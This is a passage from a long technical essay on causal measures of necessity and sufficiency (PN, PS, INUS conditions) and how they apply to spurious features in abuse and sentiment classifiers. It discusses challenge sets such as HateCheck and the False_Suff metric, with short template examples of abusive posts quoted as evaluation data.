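For most real questions, nobody has run the experiment, and the assumptions are hard to defend. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024), which derives efficient estimators for PN and PS, warns that monotonicity may fail in practice, as may an alternative assumption about the independence of the potential outcomes. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of what causes what to narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds.

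### Scores for an algorithm's decisions

The outcome Y can also be a program's decision. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that computes PN, PS and PNS for decisions such as loan approvals. Its necessity score is the probability that an approved applicant would have been rejected if some attribute had taken a different value. Its sufficiency score is the probability that a rejected applicant would have been approved if the attribute had taken a different value.

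Each score also depends on a context, a list of other attributes that the applicants must share. If the context fixes every attribute of one applicant, the score is local. In one example from Galhotra and colleagues, a rejected applicant would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the loan for furniture. If the context is empty, the score covers the whole population and is global. When an attribute has more than two values, LEWIS compares every pair of values and reports the highest score.

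Galhotra and colleagues tested the global scores on a model trained on German credit records. An applicant's credit history and current account status had sufficiency scores close to 1 but low necessity scores. Improving either was very likely to turn a rejection into an approval, but worsening one seldom reversed an approval because the applicant's other strengths made up for it. Age showed the opposite pattern in a model that predicted high incomes from American census data.

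Galhotra and colleagues also prove that if no causal path leads from an attribute to the decision, all three scores are zero in every context, however strongly the two are correlated. Without such a path, setting the attribute never changes the decision, so it can't turn a positive decision negative or a negative one positive.

The path in this theorem leads to the decision, which may differ from the real outcome. A program that reads a barometer and forecasts storms has a causal path from the mercury to the forecast, so the mercury can score highly for the forecast while scoring zero for the storm. A test for false rules has to find this mismatch, which is easy to miss if the analyst uses a diagram of the world that leaves out the program. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024) simulated an attribute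 that shared a common cause with the outcome but did not affect it. The attribute scored 0 and the common cause scored 1. But the zero followed from the diagram, which had no arrow from the attribute to the outcome, so it doesn't show whether the trained classifier used the attribute.

LEWIS uses such a diagram to estimate its scores from past decisions. If the user has none, it assumes no confounding and monotonicity. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the scores then measure correlation, which has a causal meaning only if those assumptions are true. In a simulation by Takahashi and colleagues with seven attributes, PNS scores estimated without a diagram were off by 0.17 on average. The average error fell to 0.003 when an algorithm suited to the data first inferred a diagram. But inferred diagrams helped little when the relationships were nonlinear and the noise was normally distributed,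 perhaps because monotonicity no longer held.

### Asking the model and asking the annotators

Researchers who can run a model themselves often don't need these estimates. They can submit a post with an emotion word, submit it again without the word, and see both potential outcomes. To find PN for a classifier's predictions, they remove the emotion word from flagged posts that contain one and measure the fraction that are no longer flagged. To find PS, they add an emotion word to unflagged posts that have none and measure the fraction that become flagged. Because they compare each post with an edited version of itself, confounding among the original posts doesn't bias the results, and monotonicity doesn't have to hold.

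The labels are harder to test than the model. Annotators judged only the posts they saw, so there is no record of how they would have judged a different version. Researchers can hire people to label edited posts, but every edit requires a new judgement, and having read the original may change how someone judges the edited version. If the outcome is an illness or an unpaid loan, no one can rerun the process. Comparing a model with its labels therefore usually means comparing a measurement for the model with an estimate for the labels.

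Even for the model, this method gives a single answer only if the same input always produces the same output. The imaginary "lottery" classifier flags 80% of posts with an emotion word and 20% of those without. Suppose it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flags a post if the number is below the relevant rate. PN is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75 if it reuses the same number for both versions of a post, but 0.8 if it draws a new number for each version. Pearl proved more generally that when a model specifies only the probability of each outcome, PN has no unique value. For a language model that picks its answers partly at random, the change in the probability of an answer is therefore a safer measure than PN.

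Researchers also have to decide what replaces the feature. In "They are disgusting", replacing "disgusting" with "early" would remove the abuse, but replacing it with "stupid" would not. Watson and colleagues ran into this problem with a film review classifier that had wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. They wanted to replace the words, in every possible combination, with a neutral filler, but the classifier also labelled the usual filler, a token for unknown words, as positive. They used "plate" instead, and found that replacing "read", "forget" or "movie" with it made the prediction negative. LEWIS avoids choosing a replacement by reporting the highest score over all pairs of values, but a high global score may then reflect a single unusual pair.

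Like the simple proportions, PN and PS depend on the population, and a global score can hide large differences between groups. In the German credit data, Galhotra and colleagues found that a better current account was more likely to reverse a rejection for older applicants than for younger ones, whose short credit histories still counted against them.

Finally, an attribute can influence a decision through other attributes. Galhotra and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation of an online shop that set prices by the customer's distance from competing stores. Income was not an input, so editing the input could not show an effect of income. But people on lower incomes tended to live further away and paid more. LEWIS counts this indirect influence, which is useful in an audit for discrimination. For a suspected false rule about emotion words, the right question is the narrower one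 of whether changing only the word would remove the flag. A calmer writer would have written a text that differed in much more than one word, so a flag that disappeared after a complete rewrite would not show what the word had contributed.

### The case for conditional probabilities

Watson and colleagues defend the simpler measures, P(outcome | feature) for sufficiency and P(feature | outcome) for necessity. They argue that Pearl's PN is a kind of sufficiency, because it measures whether removing the feature is enough to remove the outcome. PN does not measure the share of outcomes that involve the feature, and Pearl has no measure that does. They also object to Galhotra and colleagues' complaint that explanations based on correlation can be "incorrect and misleading", arguing that people often use necessity and sufficiency without any causal meaning.

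The examples show how little one pair of measures determines the other. The table assumes that the barometer never fails and that the gambler bets on heads half the time:

| Feature and outcome | P(outcome given feature) | P(feature given outcome) | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling barometer, storm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marksman A's shot, death | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet on heads, win | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
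| High exposure to fallout, leukaemia death | 0.0004 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.0002 |

Watson and colleagues are right that PN leaves out something important. A moderator who knew that emotion words had a PN of 0.75 would still not know that one abusive post in five contains none. But the conditional measures can't replace the counterfactual ones. Watson and colleagues can express PN and PS in their own framework only by applying their formulas to a population of cases in which someone has already carried out the interventions. The causal information has to come from those interventions, because the barometer and the marksman have identical conditional probabilities.

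The claim that a word is enough to make a model flag a post is causal, so a high P(flag | word) can't establish it. If every post with the word is flagged but PS is 0, adding the word to unflagged posts never gets them flagged, so the model must be responding to something that usually accompanies the word. If PS is instead close to 1, adding the word gets almost any unflagged post flagged.

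## Whether a feature that fails both tests can still be a cause

The falling barometer passes both containment tests without causing the storm. Nejadgholi and colleagues make the reverse inference about emotion words: they fail both tests, so they are not a cause of abuse. The argument has four steps:

1. Negative emotion words correlate strongly with abuse.
2. They are not globally necessary for it, because offensive jokes, stereotypes and small everyday slights can do without them.
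3. They are not globally sufficient for it, because harmless posts such as "they are oppressed" contain them too.
4. So, across posts in general, the relationship is "a strong correlation, not causation".

The first three statements are true, but the fourth follows only if a cause must be necessary or sufficient for its effect in every case. Smoking causes lung cancer but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Some people who have never smoked get the disease, and most lifelong smokers don't, according to *A Legal and Epidemiological Consideration of the Causal Relationship*. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that some smokers are more susceptible than others because of their genes or earlier experiences.

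Smoking still kills people. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) reports that smokers in middle age die at about three times the rate of otherwise similar non-smokers, so two thirds of the smokers' deaths would not have happened at the non-smokers' rate. This is the epidemiologists' formula for PN again, (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67, applied to deaths from all causes, not just lung cancer.

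Tobacco companies have relied on something like the fourth step in court, arguing that smoking and lung cancer do not correspond one to one. *A Legal and Epidemiological Consideration* replies that no disease has a single cause that is both necessary and sufficient. Even tuberculosis, which requires a particular bacterium, develops in very few South Koreans, although a large share of them carry the bacterium.

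Nejadgholi and colleagues accept that an emotion word can cause the label in a single post. They deny only that the relationship is causal "at the global level". People usually allow for exceptions when they make a general causal claim. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is about smokers in general, and it is true even though most of them never get the disease. If a global causal relationship instead means one without exceptions, the fourth step is true by definition and adds nothing to the second and third.

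### Causes as parts of sufficient conditions

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explains how we can call something a cause when it is neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. In his example, investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know it was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They know it was not sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two conditions would not have started a fire without the short circuit.

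Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition: an Insufficient but Necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient for the result. In symbols, the result occurs if and only if

(A and X) or Y,

where A is the short circuit, X is everything else that A needs, and Y covers all the other ways in which the fire could have started. Neither A nor X is enough alone. To say that A caused this particular fire is also to say that A and X were both present and that nothing in Y was.

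Mackie noticed that "necessary part" is slightly too strong, because something else might have taken A's place alongside X. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) reports that by 1974 he had changed the wording to "insufficient but non-redundant part". The new wording suits emotion words. "Vile" would work as well as "disgusting" in most insults, so no particular word is necessary, but the rest of the sentence is harmless without a word of this kind.

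Epidemiologists use almost the same model. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman defined a cause as something that brings about an effect "alone or in conjunction with other causes", as quoted in *Educational note*, an article on types of causes. Textbooks draw each sufficient set as a pie whose slices are its component causes. A disease usually has several possible pies, and a component that appears in all of them is necessary, as the tuberculosis bacterium is for tuberculosis. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces these pies back to Mackie.

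An emotion word aimed at a group of people fits the formula well. Let A be the word, let X mean that the writer is describing a group in the writer's own voice, and let Y be any other form of abuse:

| Post | A | X | Y | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Those people are disgusting" | Yes | Yes | No | Abusive |
| "Those people are early" | No | Yes | No | Harmless |
| "Those sandwiches are disgusting" | Yes | No | No | Harmless |
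| "It is not acceptable to say those people are disgusting" | Yes | No | No | Harmless |
| The post that ties human worth to melanin | No | Yes | Yes | Abusive |

The third and fourth posts show that the word is not sufficient for abuse, and the last shows that it is not necessary. But the first two posts differ only in that word, and the first is abusive while the second is a remark about punctuality. So the word fails both tests, yet it still makes the first post abusive.

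The formula also shows what PN and PS measure. Suppose X holds in 75% of posts and Y in 20%, independently of each other and of the emotion word. A post with the word is abusive if X or Y holds, so 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 80% of these posts are abusive. A post without it is abusive only if Y holds, so 20% are abusive, as in the table of 10,000 posts. Removing the word from an abusive post makes it harmless unless Y holds, so PN is (0.75 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.75. Adding the word to a harmless post makes it abusive if X holds, so PS is also 0.75.

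PS therefore equals the frequency of X among the posts in question. On a cooking forum, where X might hold in only 10% of posts, PS would fall to 0.1 and PN to 0.08 / 0.28 = 0.29, even though the word would still have the same effect whenever X holds.

However, PN and PS don't identify X. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that several mechanisms are often compatible with the same counterfactual effect. This is a serious gap for someone building a classifier, because the model has to learn X. It may learn that emotion words matter without learning when they matter.

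Meeting Mackie's definition doesn't prove that something is a cause either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, Mackie held that causes are INUS conditions "at a minimum". The falling barometer also seems to meet the definition, though it is not a cause. The table of 10,000 posts can't distinguish between the two explanations, the words themselves and the writers' hostility, because its figures fit both. The word fails both containment tests in either case, so failing them doesn't show whether it is a cause.

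### What a test for false sufficiency needs

Nejadgholi and colleagues' test doesn't need the fourth step. It needs only the third, that if the word alone doesn't determine the label, it shouldn't determine the prediction. One harmless post that contains an emotion word shows that the word alone doesn't determine the label, whatever we think about causation. Nejadgholi and colleagues come close to making this point when they avoid the term "spurious correlation" because it usually implies an irrelevant feature.

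The mistake matters more when it leads a developer to make the model ignore emotion words. That would be ideal if the words were mere correlates of abuse, like "pizza" in a review by someone who likes pizza. But a model that ignored them would treat "Those people are disgusting" and "Those people are early" alike, and would get one of them wrong.

Mackie's idea of a causal field helps separate the two questions. A causal field is the range of cases within which we look for a cause, and a cause has to distinguish the cases in the field that have the effect from those that don't. If the field is everyone exposed to a certain dose of radiation, the radiation can't explain why some of them developed skin cancer, because they all received it. Likewise, an emotion word can help explain why some posts are abusive if the field is all posts, but if the field is only posts that contain an emotion word,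 the explanation has to come from the rest of the text. A model that has learned a false rule gives the answer for all posts when the question is about posts that contain an emotion word.

### Irrelevant features and insufficient ones

Joshi and colleagues classify features by their probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) to capture the difference between "pizza" and "disgusting". They define both for one feature in one context, then average over contexts. To remove a feature, they replace it with a random alternative that fits the sentence.

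The film title "Titanic" has a low PN and a low PS for positive sentiment. Replacing it with another title leaves a review as favourable as before, except in rare cases such as a review that praises a film by comparing it to *Titanic*. The word "not" has a high PN, because removing it tends to change the label, but Joshi and colleagues judge its PS to be low, because its effect depends on the other words. They call features like "Titanic" irrelevant and features like "not" necessary. The term "necessary" is unfortunate, since a review can be negative without containing "not" ("the film was dull"), so the word is not globally necessary. It is necessary only in the sense that many reviews containing it would have a different label without it.

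The task was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. To estimate PN, they masked the feature in 20 randomly chosen pairs, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap (the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first) and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, 0.8 could easily have been 0.6 or 0.9, but the gap between negation and punctuation is too wide to be due to chance.

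The figure for word overlap is harder to interpret. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Changing "actor" to "teacher" reduces the overlap and breaks the inference, but it also changes who paid. Changing "the actor" to "an actor" also reduces the overlap but leaves the inference intact. A PN of 0.7 therefore depends as much on which replacements the language model happened to choose as on overlap itself.

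Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, so a feature is completely non-spurious only if adding it always produces the label. They admit that this may be too strict for language, because context can arguably change the effect of any feature, which would make every feature spurious to some degree. In practice, they suggest treating a feature as non-spurious if its spuriousness is low. "The movie is brilliant" would count as non-spurious, because adding it to a neutral review is likely to make the review positive.

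The measure gives odd results outside language. Most lifelong smokers never get lung cancer, so smoking would be more than 50% spurious as a cause of it, assuming non-smokers would have fared no worse than smokers did if they had smoked. The measure also depends on the population. The emotion word's spuriousness is 0.25 in one of the two invented forums and 0.9 in the other, although its role in a sentence is the same in both.

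A more basic problem is that a high PS doesn't guarantee global sufficiency. Suppose again that the only reviews are "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". To find the PS of "not" for a negative label, we start from reviews that lack "not" and are positive. The only one is "good", and adding "not" makes it negative. PS is therefore 1 and spuriousness is 0, yet "not bad" is a positive review that contains "not". The formula doesn't account for this exception because it leaves out reviews that were already negative, including "bad", which becomes positive when "not" is added. If we instead put "not" into every review regardless of its label, half of the results would be negative, which better describes the word's effect.

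Inserting one "not" into a long favourable review often won't change the verdict, so Joshi and colleagues may be right that the PS of "not" is low in practice, though they did not estimate it. Their distinction between irrelevant and insufficient features doesn't depend on whether that PS is low, because "not" and "Titanic" already differ in PN.

### Balancing the data

A common remedy for an unwanted correlation is to balance the training data, so that each label is equally common among examples with the feature. Joshi and colleagues argue that this removes a model's only reason to use an irrelevant feature. They argue that it should have a different effect when the label depends on the feature, because examples with and without the feature may still call for different kinds of reasoning.

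They tested this in 2022 with RoBERTa and MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For the irrelevant feature, they used a double exclamation mark added to the end of some second sentences. For the other feature, word overlap, they compared pairs in which more than 80% of the words in the second sentence also appeared in the first with pairs in which fewer than 20% did. They balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other.

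With exclamation marks, the choice of training group made little difference. With word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially those where the second sentence follows from the first. Overlap and label were uncorrelated in its training data, but the high-overlap examples didn't teach it what the low-overlap pairs require. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week", a high-overlap pair, requires knowing that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms, while inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada", a low-overlap pair, requires knowing that northern Canada is cold.

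The comparison has limits. The exclamation marks were artificial, so the pairs with and without them were otherwise much alike, whereas the overlap groups differed in many ways. A natural but irrelevant feature might show a similar gap. For example, reviews that mention "Titanic" probably differ from other reviews in more than the title. A developer would also normally train on both balanced groups together, but these models saw only one. Still, the experiment shows that balanced labels don't make up for a lack of varied examples.

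Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the models still represented each feature after balancing, by scoring how easily a simple classifier could read it from the model's representation (higher is easier). Balancing by subsampling cut the score for the exclamation marks from 47.6 to 10.2. The score for word overlap went from 3.5 to 3.6, and the score for negation stayed at 2.6. We should expect a steady score if the label depends on the feature, because a model that has learned what "not good" means has also kept the information that "not" is there. But the drop for exclamation marks depended on the method. Of three other techniques for breaking the correlation, one brought the score down to 14.7 and the other two left it above 40.

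Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler, artificial task, training small networks on sequences of ten symbols. In one version, the label depended on whether the first two symbols matched, and the symbol "2" was irrelevant. In the other, a "2" reversed the label, much as "not" does. When "2" no longer correlated with the label, it became harder to detect in the representation in the first version but stayed easy to detect in the second.

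### What a good model should do with the feature

The rule in *Competency Problems* that no single feature should carry information about the label leaves no room for this distinction. The paper proposes a statistical test for violations. If a feature appears n times, and a share p̂ of those examples have the label when p₀ would be expected by chance, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

For the emotion word in the 10,000 posts, p̂ is 0.8, p₀ is 0.5 and n is 5,000, so z is about 42. A word that appeared 10,000 times and had the label in just 53% of cases would have a z of 6. Both values exceed the strict cut-off of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues used for the 28,000 words in SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. The test is good at finding correlations too large to be chance, including small ones that other methods miss, but it can't distinguish a word that affects the label,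 such as "disgusting", from one that is only correlated with it, such as "pizza".

Gardner and colleagues concede that the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is useful for classifying reviews accurately. They object that a model can use it without understanding how the word works in a sentence, so a dataset that contains it is a poor test of understanding. This is sensible advice about test data, but it fails as a rule for judging the output of a working classifier, because even a perfect one would flag 80% of the posts with an emotion word and 20% of the others.

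Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that the rule works even for data. A training set might contain four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every single word appears equally often under both labels, as the rule requires. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every pair of words as well would leave nothing to learn in this example. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balance removes all the misleading correlations and keeps the useful ones.

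They also argue that we shouldn't want to find it. Writers leave most of the context unstated, and readers fill it in with what is usually true. Someone who hears that a friend has received a gift assumes the friend is pleased. A reader who sees only "They are disgusting" has to guess whether "they" are people or sandwiches, and a model that had unlearned every correlation would have no basis for guessing.

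This casts doubt on one of Gardner and colleagues' experiments. They gave models single words with no other text and found that the models assigned more probability to the label each word was associated with in training. In a model trained on SNLI, the average probability of "contradiction" was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. But without context, a model can do no better than rely on a word's usual meaning. Relying on it would be a fault only if the model did so when it had context, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not show how a model treats the words in full sentences.

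Guessing also has dangers. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, though the sentence doesn't show whether the writer was pleased. They suggest letting models abstain or ask for more information, which in content moderation could mean passing the post to a person. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which they say a model should not use as defaults.

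In 2022, Schwartz and Stanovsky hoped that large language models would help, and so did Joshi and colleagues. They reasoned that a model that needs only instructions and a few examples doesn't learn the quirks of a big labelled dataset. They were only partly right, since the errors of GPT-4o and MiniMax described earlier also involved harmless posts with offensive or hateful wording.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) states the requirement in terms of changes instead of correlations. An analyst chooses something, Z, that should not affect the prediction, and the model is counterfactually invariant if changing Z, and whatever in the text depends on it, never changes the output. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change a sentiment score.

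This is the right demand for irrelevant features, and it has practical benefits. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether shoppers had found a review helpful, using data in which favourable reviews were mostly unhelpful and unfavourable ones mostly helpful. When they reversed that pattern in the test data, the ordinary model did worse than chance. Models trained with a penalty that discouraged dependence on sentiment did much better, though they were slightly less accurate on data like the training set.

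Requiring invariance is wrong for emotion words, because the model would then have to treat "disgusting" and "early" the same way. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that an invariant model can discard information that would be useful in every setting. Joshi and colleagues object that that paper's main results assume "purely spurious" associations, and that in language the label usually depends on the feature.

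The objection has less force against Veitch and colleagues' work on negation. They treated negation words in MNLI as Z, but their penalty doesn't require the model to ignore those words, which it needs. Checking invariance directly requires edited texts, so the penalty instead enforces a consequence of invariance that can be checked in ordinary data. For data like MNLI, where people wrote sentences to fit a given label, predictions should be independent of Z among examples with the same label. A perfect classifier meets that condition even if it relies heavily on "not". The penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst-performing combination of label and negation, with little loss in overall accuracy.

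The same condition gives sensible results for the three imaginary classifiers. The contextual classifier satisfies it because its error rate is the same in every cell of the table, while the lookup classifier fails badly. The contextual classifier would fail too if the condition were stricter and required the overall share of flagged posts to be the same with and without the word, because it flags 74% of posts with the word and 26% of posts without it.

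The right condition depends on how the data came about. In one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments, a penalty that enforced the wrong condition made a model more sensitive to the changes it was supposed to ignore. The choice is hard for abuse data because annotators label a post after reading it, so the text causes the label, but the writer's hostility may also have shaped the text.

Eisenstein, one of Veitch's co-authors, concludes from the example of the negated adjectives that requiring zero correlation is not equivalent to requiring invariance. The example also shows that zero correlation is rarely possible. Unless writers use negation in exactly half of all reviews of each kind, either the adjective or the negation will correlate with the label, and a larger grammar would need many more such coincidences. Eisenstein therefore recommends focusing on features that correlate with the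 label but could change without affecting it, such as actors' names in a film review.

Picking out those features requires knowledge of the subject. Eisenstein argues that any useful definition of "spurious" depends on such knowledge, and emotion words support this view. Counting posts can't show whether "disgusting" is more like "pizza" or more like "not", but a person can tell at once by reading "Those people are disgusting" and "Those people are early".

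## Testing sufficiency with inputs that all contain the feature

Swapping "disgusting" for "early" shows whether the word matters to the label. But even a good model changes its prediction when a word like "not" is removed, so that change doesn't reveal a fault. To find out whether a model treats a word as enough by itself to determine the label, we have to keep the word and change the rest. Joshi and colleagues describe a test that does this with a challenge set, made up of two groups of examples that share the feature but have different labels.

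### Why a model that ignores context scores 50%

To build a challenge set, researchers choose a feature and write or collect inputs that all contain it, ideally half of them abusive and half harmless. Human annotators confirm the labels. The researchers then run the model on every input and count its correct predictions in each group.

Suppose a model reacts only to emotion words, and every post in the set contains one. The model then can't distinguish the abusive half of the posts from the harmless half. If it flags every post, it is right about the abusive half and wrong about the harmless half. If it flags a random share q of the posts, it is right, on average, about q of the abusive half and 1 − q of the harmless half. Its average accuracy is then (q + 1 − q) / 2 = 50%, whatever q is.

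Using equal numbers of abusive and non-abusive posts makes it easier to detect a model that flags every post containing the feature. In the invented example, 80% of the 5,000 posts with an emotion word were abusive, so flagging all of them would be right 80% of the time. In a balanced set, it would be right only half the time. But a score of 50% doesn't prove that the model relies on the feature, because a model that never flags anything also scores 50%.

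### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of such tests for hate speech classifiers. The researchers first listed 59 abilities that a classifier should have, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hate to condemn it. The researchers kept the 29 abilities for which they could write short posts with clear labels. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

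Eighteen of the 29 tests consist of hateful posts, and the other 11 consist of harmless posts that resemble them. Most posts come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five trained annotators judged each of the 3,901 posts, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the posts. Röttger and colleagues removed the remaining posts and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

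Two of the tests together form a nearly balanced challenge set for very negative descriptions of a group. F2 has 140 hateful posts, such as "[group] are disgusting", and F21 has 141 harmless posts that denounce hate, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting".

Röttger and colleagues tested four models in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of BERT, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset. The others were Perspective and SiftNinja, both commercial services. The table shows the share of posts that each model flagged as hateful in F2, in F21 and in two further tests with harmless posts:

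| Type of post | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: "[group] are disgusting" | 89% | 84% | 96% | 0% |
| Harmless: "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |
| Harmless: "We are a group of [group]" | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Harmless: "All cocktails like these are vile" | 12% | 15% | 5% | 0% |

If we give F2 and F21 equal weight, Perspective and the two BERT models get between 57% and 59% right, not much better than a model that ignores context. But the last two rows suggest that they fail for different reasons. The Davidson model flagged 79% of neutral statements about a group, so the group's name was apparently often enough for it to flag a post, even without a word like "disgusting". Perspective flagged few neutral statements and hardly any insults to cocktails, but it flagged most posts that combined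 a group with a hateful description. Neither the group nor the negative word was sufficient alone for it, but the two together nearly were.

A challenge set can show that a model ignores context without showing which part of the shared wording it reacts to. To identify that part, we need harmless posts that contain only some of the wording.

### Three abuse classifiers at every threshold

The figures for Perspective depend on the 50% threshold that Röttger and colleagues chose. Platforms choose different thresholds, so Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted a comparison that would not depend on any single threshold. In 2023 they ran three public classifiers on 140 posts from F2 and 140 from F21. All three were versions of RoBERTa, known by the names of their training data as Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval.

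For each classifier, Nejadgholi and colleagues plotted accuracy against the threshold, from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the curve. A classifier that separates the hateful posts from the harmless ones at most thresholds has a large area. Their measure of false global sufficiency is

False_Suff = 1 − area under the accuracy curve.

It was 0.40 for Jigsaw, 0.41 for Civil Comments and 0.50 for TweetEval. Over a wide range of thresholds, all three classifiers flagged most of the hateful posts and most of the harmless ones. The TweetEval classifier did worst, giving both kinds of post similar scores.

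The difference between 0.40 and 0.41 is too small to be meaningful. Each template is repeated for seven groups, so the 140 posts contain only about 20 different sentence patterns, and a few unusual ones could easily reverse the order of Jigsaw and Civil Comments.

Nejadgholi and colleagues then wrote a second challenge set about groups that HateCheck does not cover, such as doctors, teachers, Canadians and football players. For each of four emotions, they wrote five abusive and five harmless templates and filled them with eight groups, which gave 40 posts of each kind. For fear, "[group] are just so scary" is abusive and "[group] are threatened by these policies" is harmless. These are the False_Suff scores:

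| Emotion | Jigsaw | Civil Comments | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Sadness | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Fear | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Anger | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

TweetEval again had the highest score for every emotion, although its lead over Civil Comments on anger was negligible. All three classifiers did better here than on the HateCheck posts, possibly because the names of protected groups raised their scores for harmless posts in the first test, as they seem to have done for BERT.

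Another possible reason is that a post's wording in the second set can reveal its label. In HateCheck, "disgusting" appears in both hateful and harmless posts, but the published examples from the second set use different words for the two labels: "abhorrent" (abusive) and "infuriated" (harmless) for anger, and "scary" (abusive) and "threatened" (harmless) for fear. The abusive posts describe how a group seems to others, while the harmless ones describe how the group feels. A model could separate many of the posts by giving "abhorrent" a higher score than "infuriated", without using the rest of the sentence. Jigsaw's 0.08 for disgust may therefore overstate its use of context.

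### What False_Suff measures

False_Suff has a simpler form, which makes it easier to interpret. Let s be a post's score and t the threshold, and suppose the model flags the post if s is above t. On a balanced set,

accuracy at t = ½ P(s > t | abusive) + ½ P(s ≤ t | harmless).

The area under the curve is the average of this accuracy over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A post with a score of 0.7 gets a flag at every threshold below 0.7, which is 70% of them. If the post is abusive, the model is right at 70% of thresholds, and if it is harmless, at 30%. In general, an abusive post contributes s to the average and a harmless post contributes 1 − s. If m₁ is the mean score of the abusive posts and m₀ the mean score of the harmless ones, then

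area = ½ (m₁ + 1 − m₀),

False_Suff = ½ (1 − (m₁ − m₀)).

False_Suff is therefore (1 − gap) / 2, where the gap is the difference between the two mean scores. The Jigsaw result of 0.40 means that hateful posts scored on average 0.20 higher than denouncements. For TweetEval, the gap was zero to within rounding.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves a more general version of this result. If someone picks the threshold at random, with every value equally likely, the expected error rate equals the mean absolute error, the average distance between a score and the correct answer of 0 or 1. False_Suff is the same quantity for a balanced challenge set.

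A False_Suff of 0.50 means only that the two mean scores are equal. A model that scores every post 1 has a False_Suff of 0.50, but so does a model that scores every post 0. The second model misses all abuse, but it doesn't treat emotion words as sufficient. We know that TweetEval was closer to the first model only because Nejadgholi and colleagues also published the distributions of its scores.

The problem occurs in practice. If we treat each of SiftNinja's flags as a score of 1, its False_Suff on F2 and F21 is ½ (1 − (0 − 0.21)) = 0.60, the worst of the four models Röttger and colleagues tested. Perspective's is 0.43, yet it flagged 82% of the denouncements, while SiftNinja flagged 21%.

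False_Suff can also give a poor score to a model that makes no mistakes. Suppose a model gives every abusive post a score of 0.55 and every harmless post a score of 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly, so the model must be using the context. But the gap between the means is only 0.10, so False_Suff is 0.45, which is worse than Jigsaw's result. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.05 instead, False_Suff would fall to 0.05, although the model would rank the posts the same way.

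Nejadgholi and colleagues prefer widely separated scores because a model whose scores bunch together needs a carefully chosen threshold, and choosing one takes labelled data, which is expensive. This is a good reason to care about the gap, but a model can be sensitive to the threshold without relying too much on emotion words. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that their scores are useful only for comparing classifiers, but even a comparison can mislead if one classifier is more cautious than another.

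### What to report with it

*Threshold Choice Methods* argues that the right measure depends on how people will choose the threshold. If they will use the same threshold everywhere, it is the error rate at that threshold. An average over all thresholds suits someone who picks one blindly, which few developers do.

For a challenge set, the most direct measure is the share of harmless posts that the model flags at the threshold people will use. This share can be compared with the flag rates described earlier for abusive posts with the feature and harmless posts without it.

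ROC area, which is another name for the AUC described earlier, adds something that none of these rates can show. It depends only on how the model ranks the posts, so stretching or shifting all the scores leaves it unchanged. The table compares five imaginary models, each of which gives the same score to all abusive posts and the same score to all harmless ones:

| Score for abusive posts | Score for harmless posts | False_Suff | ROC area | Abusive posts flagged at 0.5 | Harmless posts flagged at 0.5 |
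|---|---|---|---|---|---|
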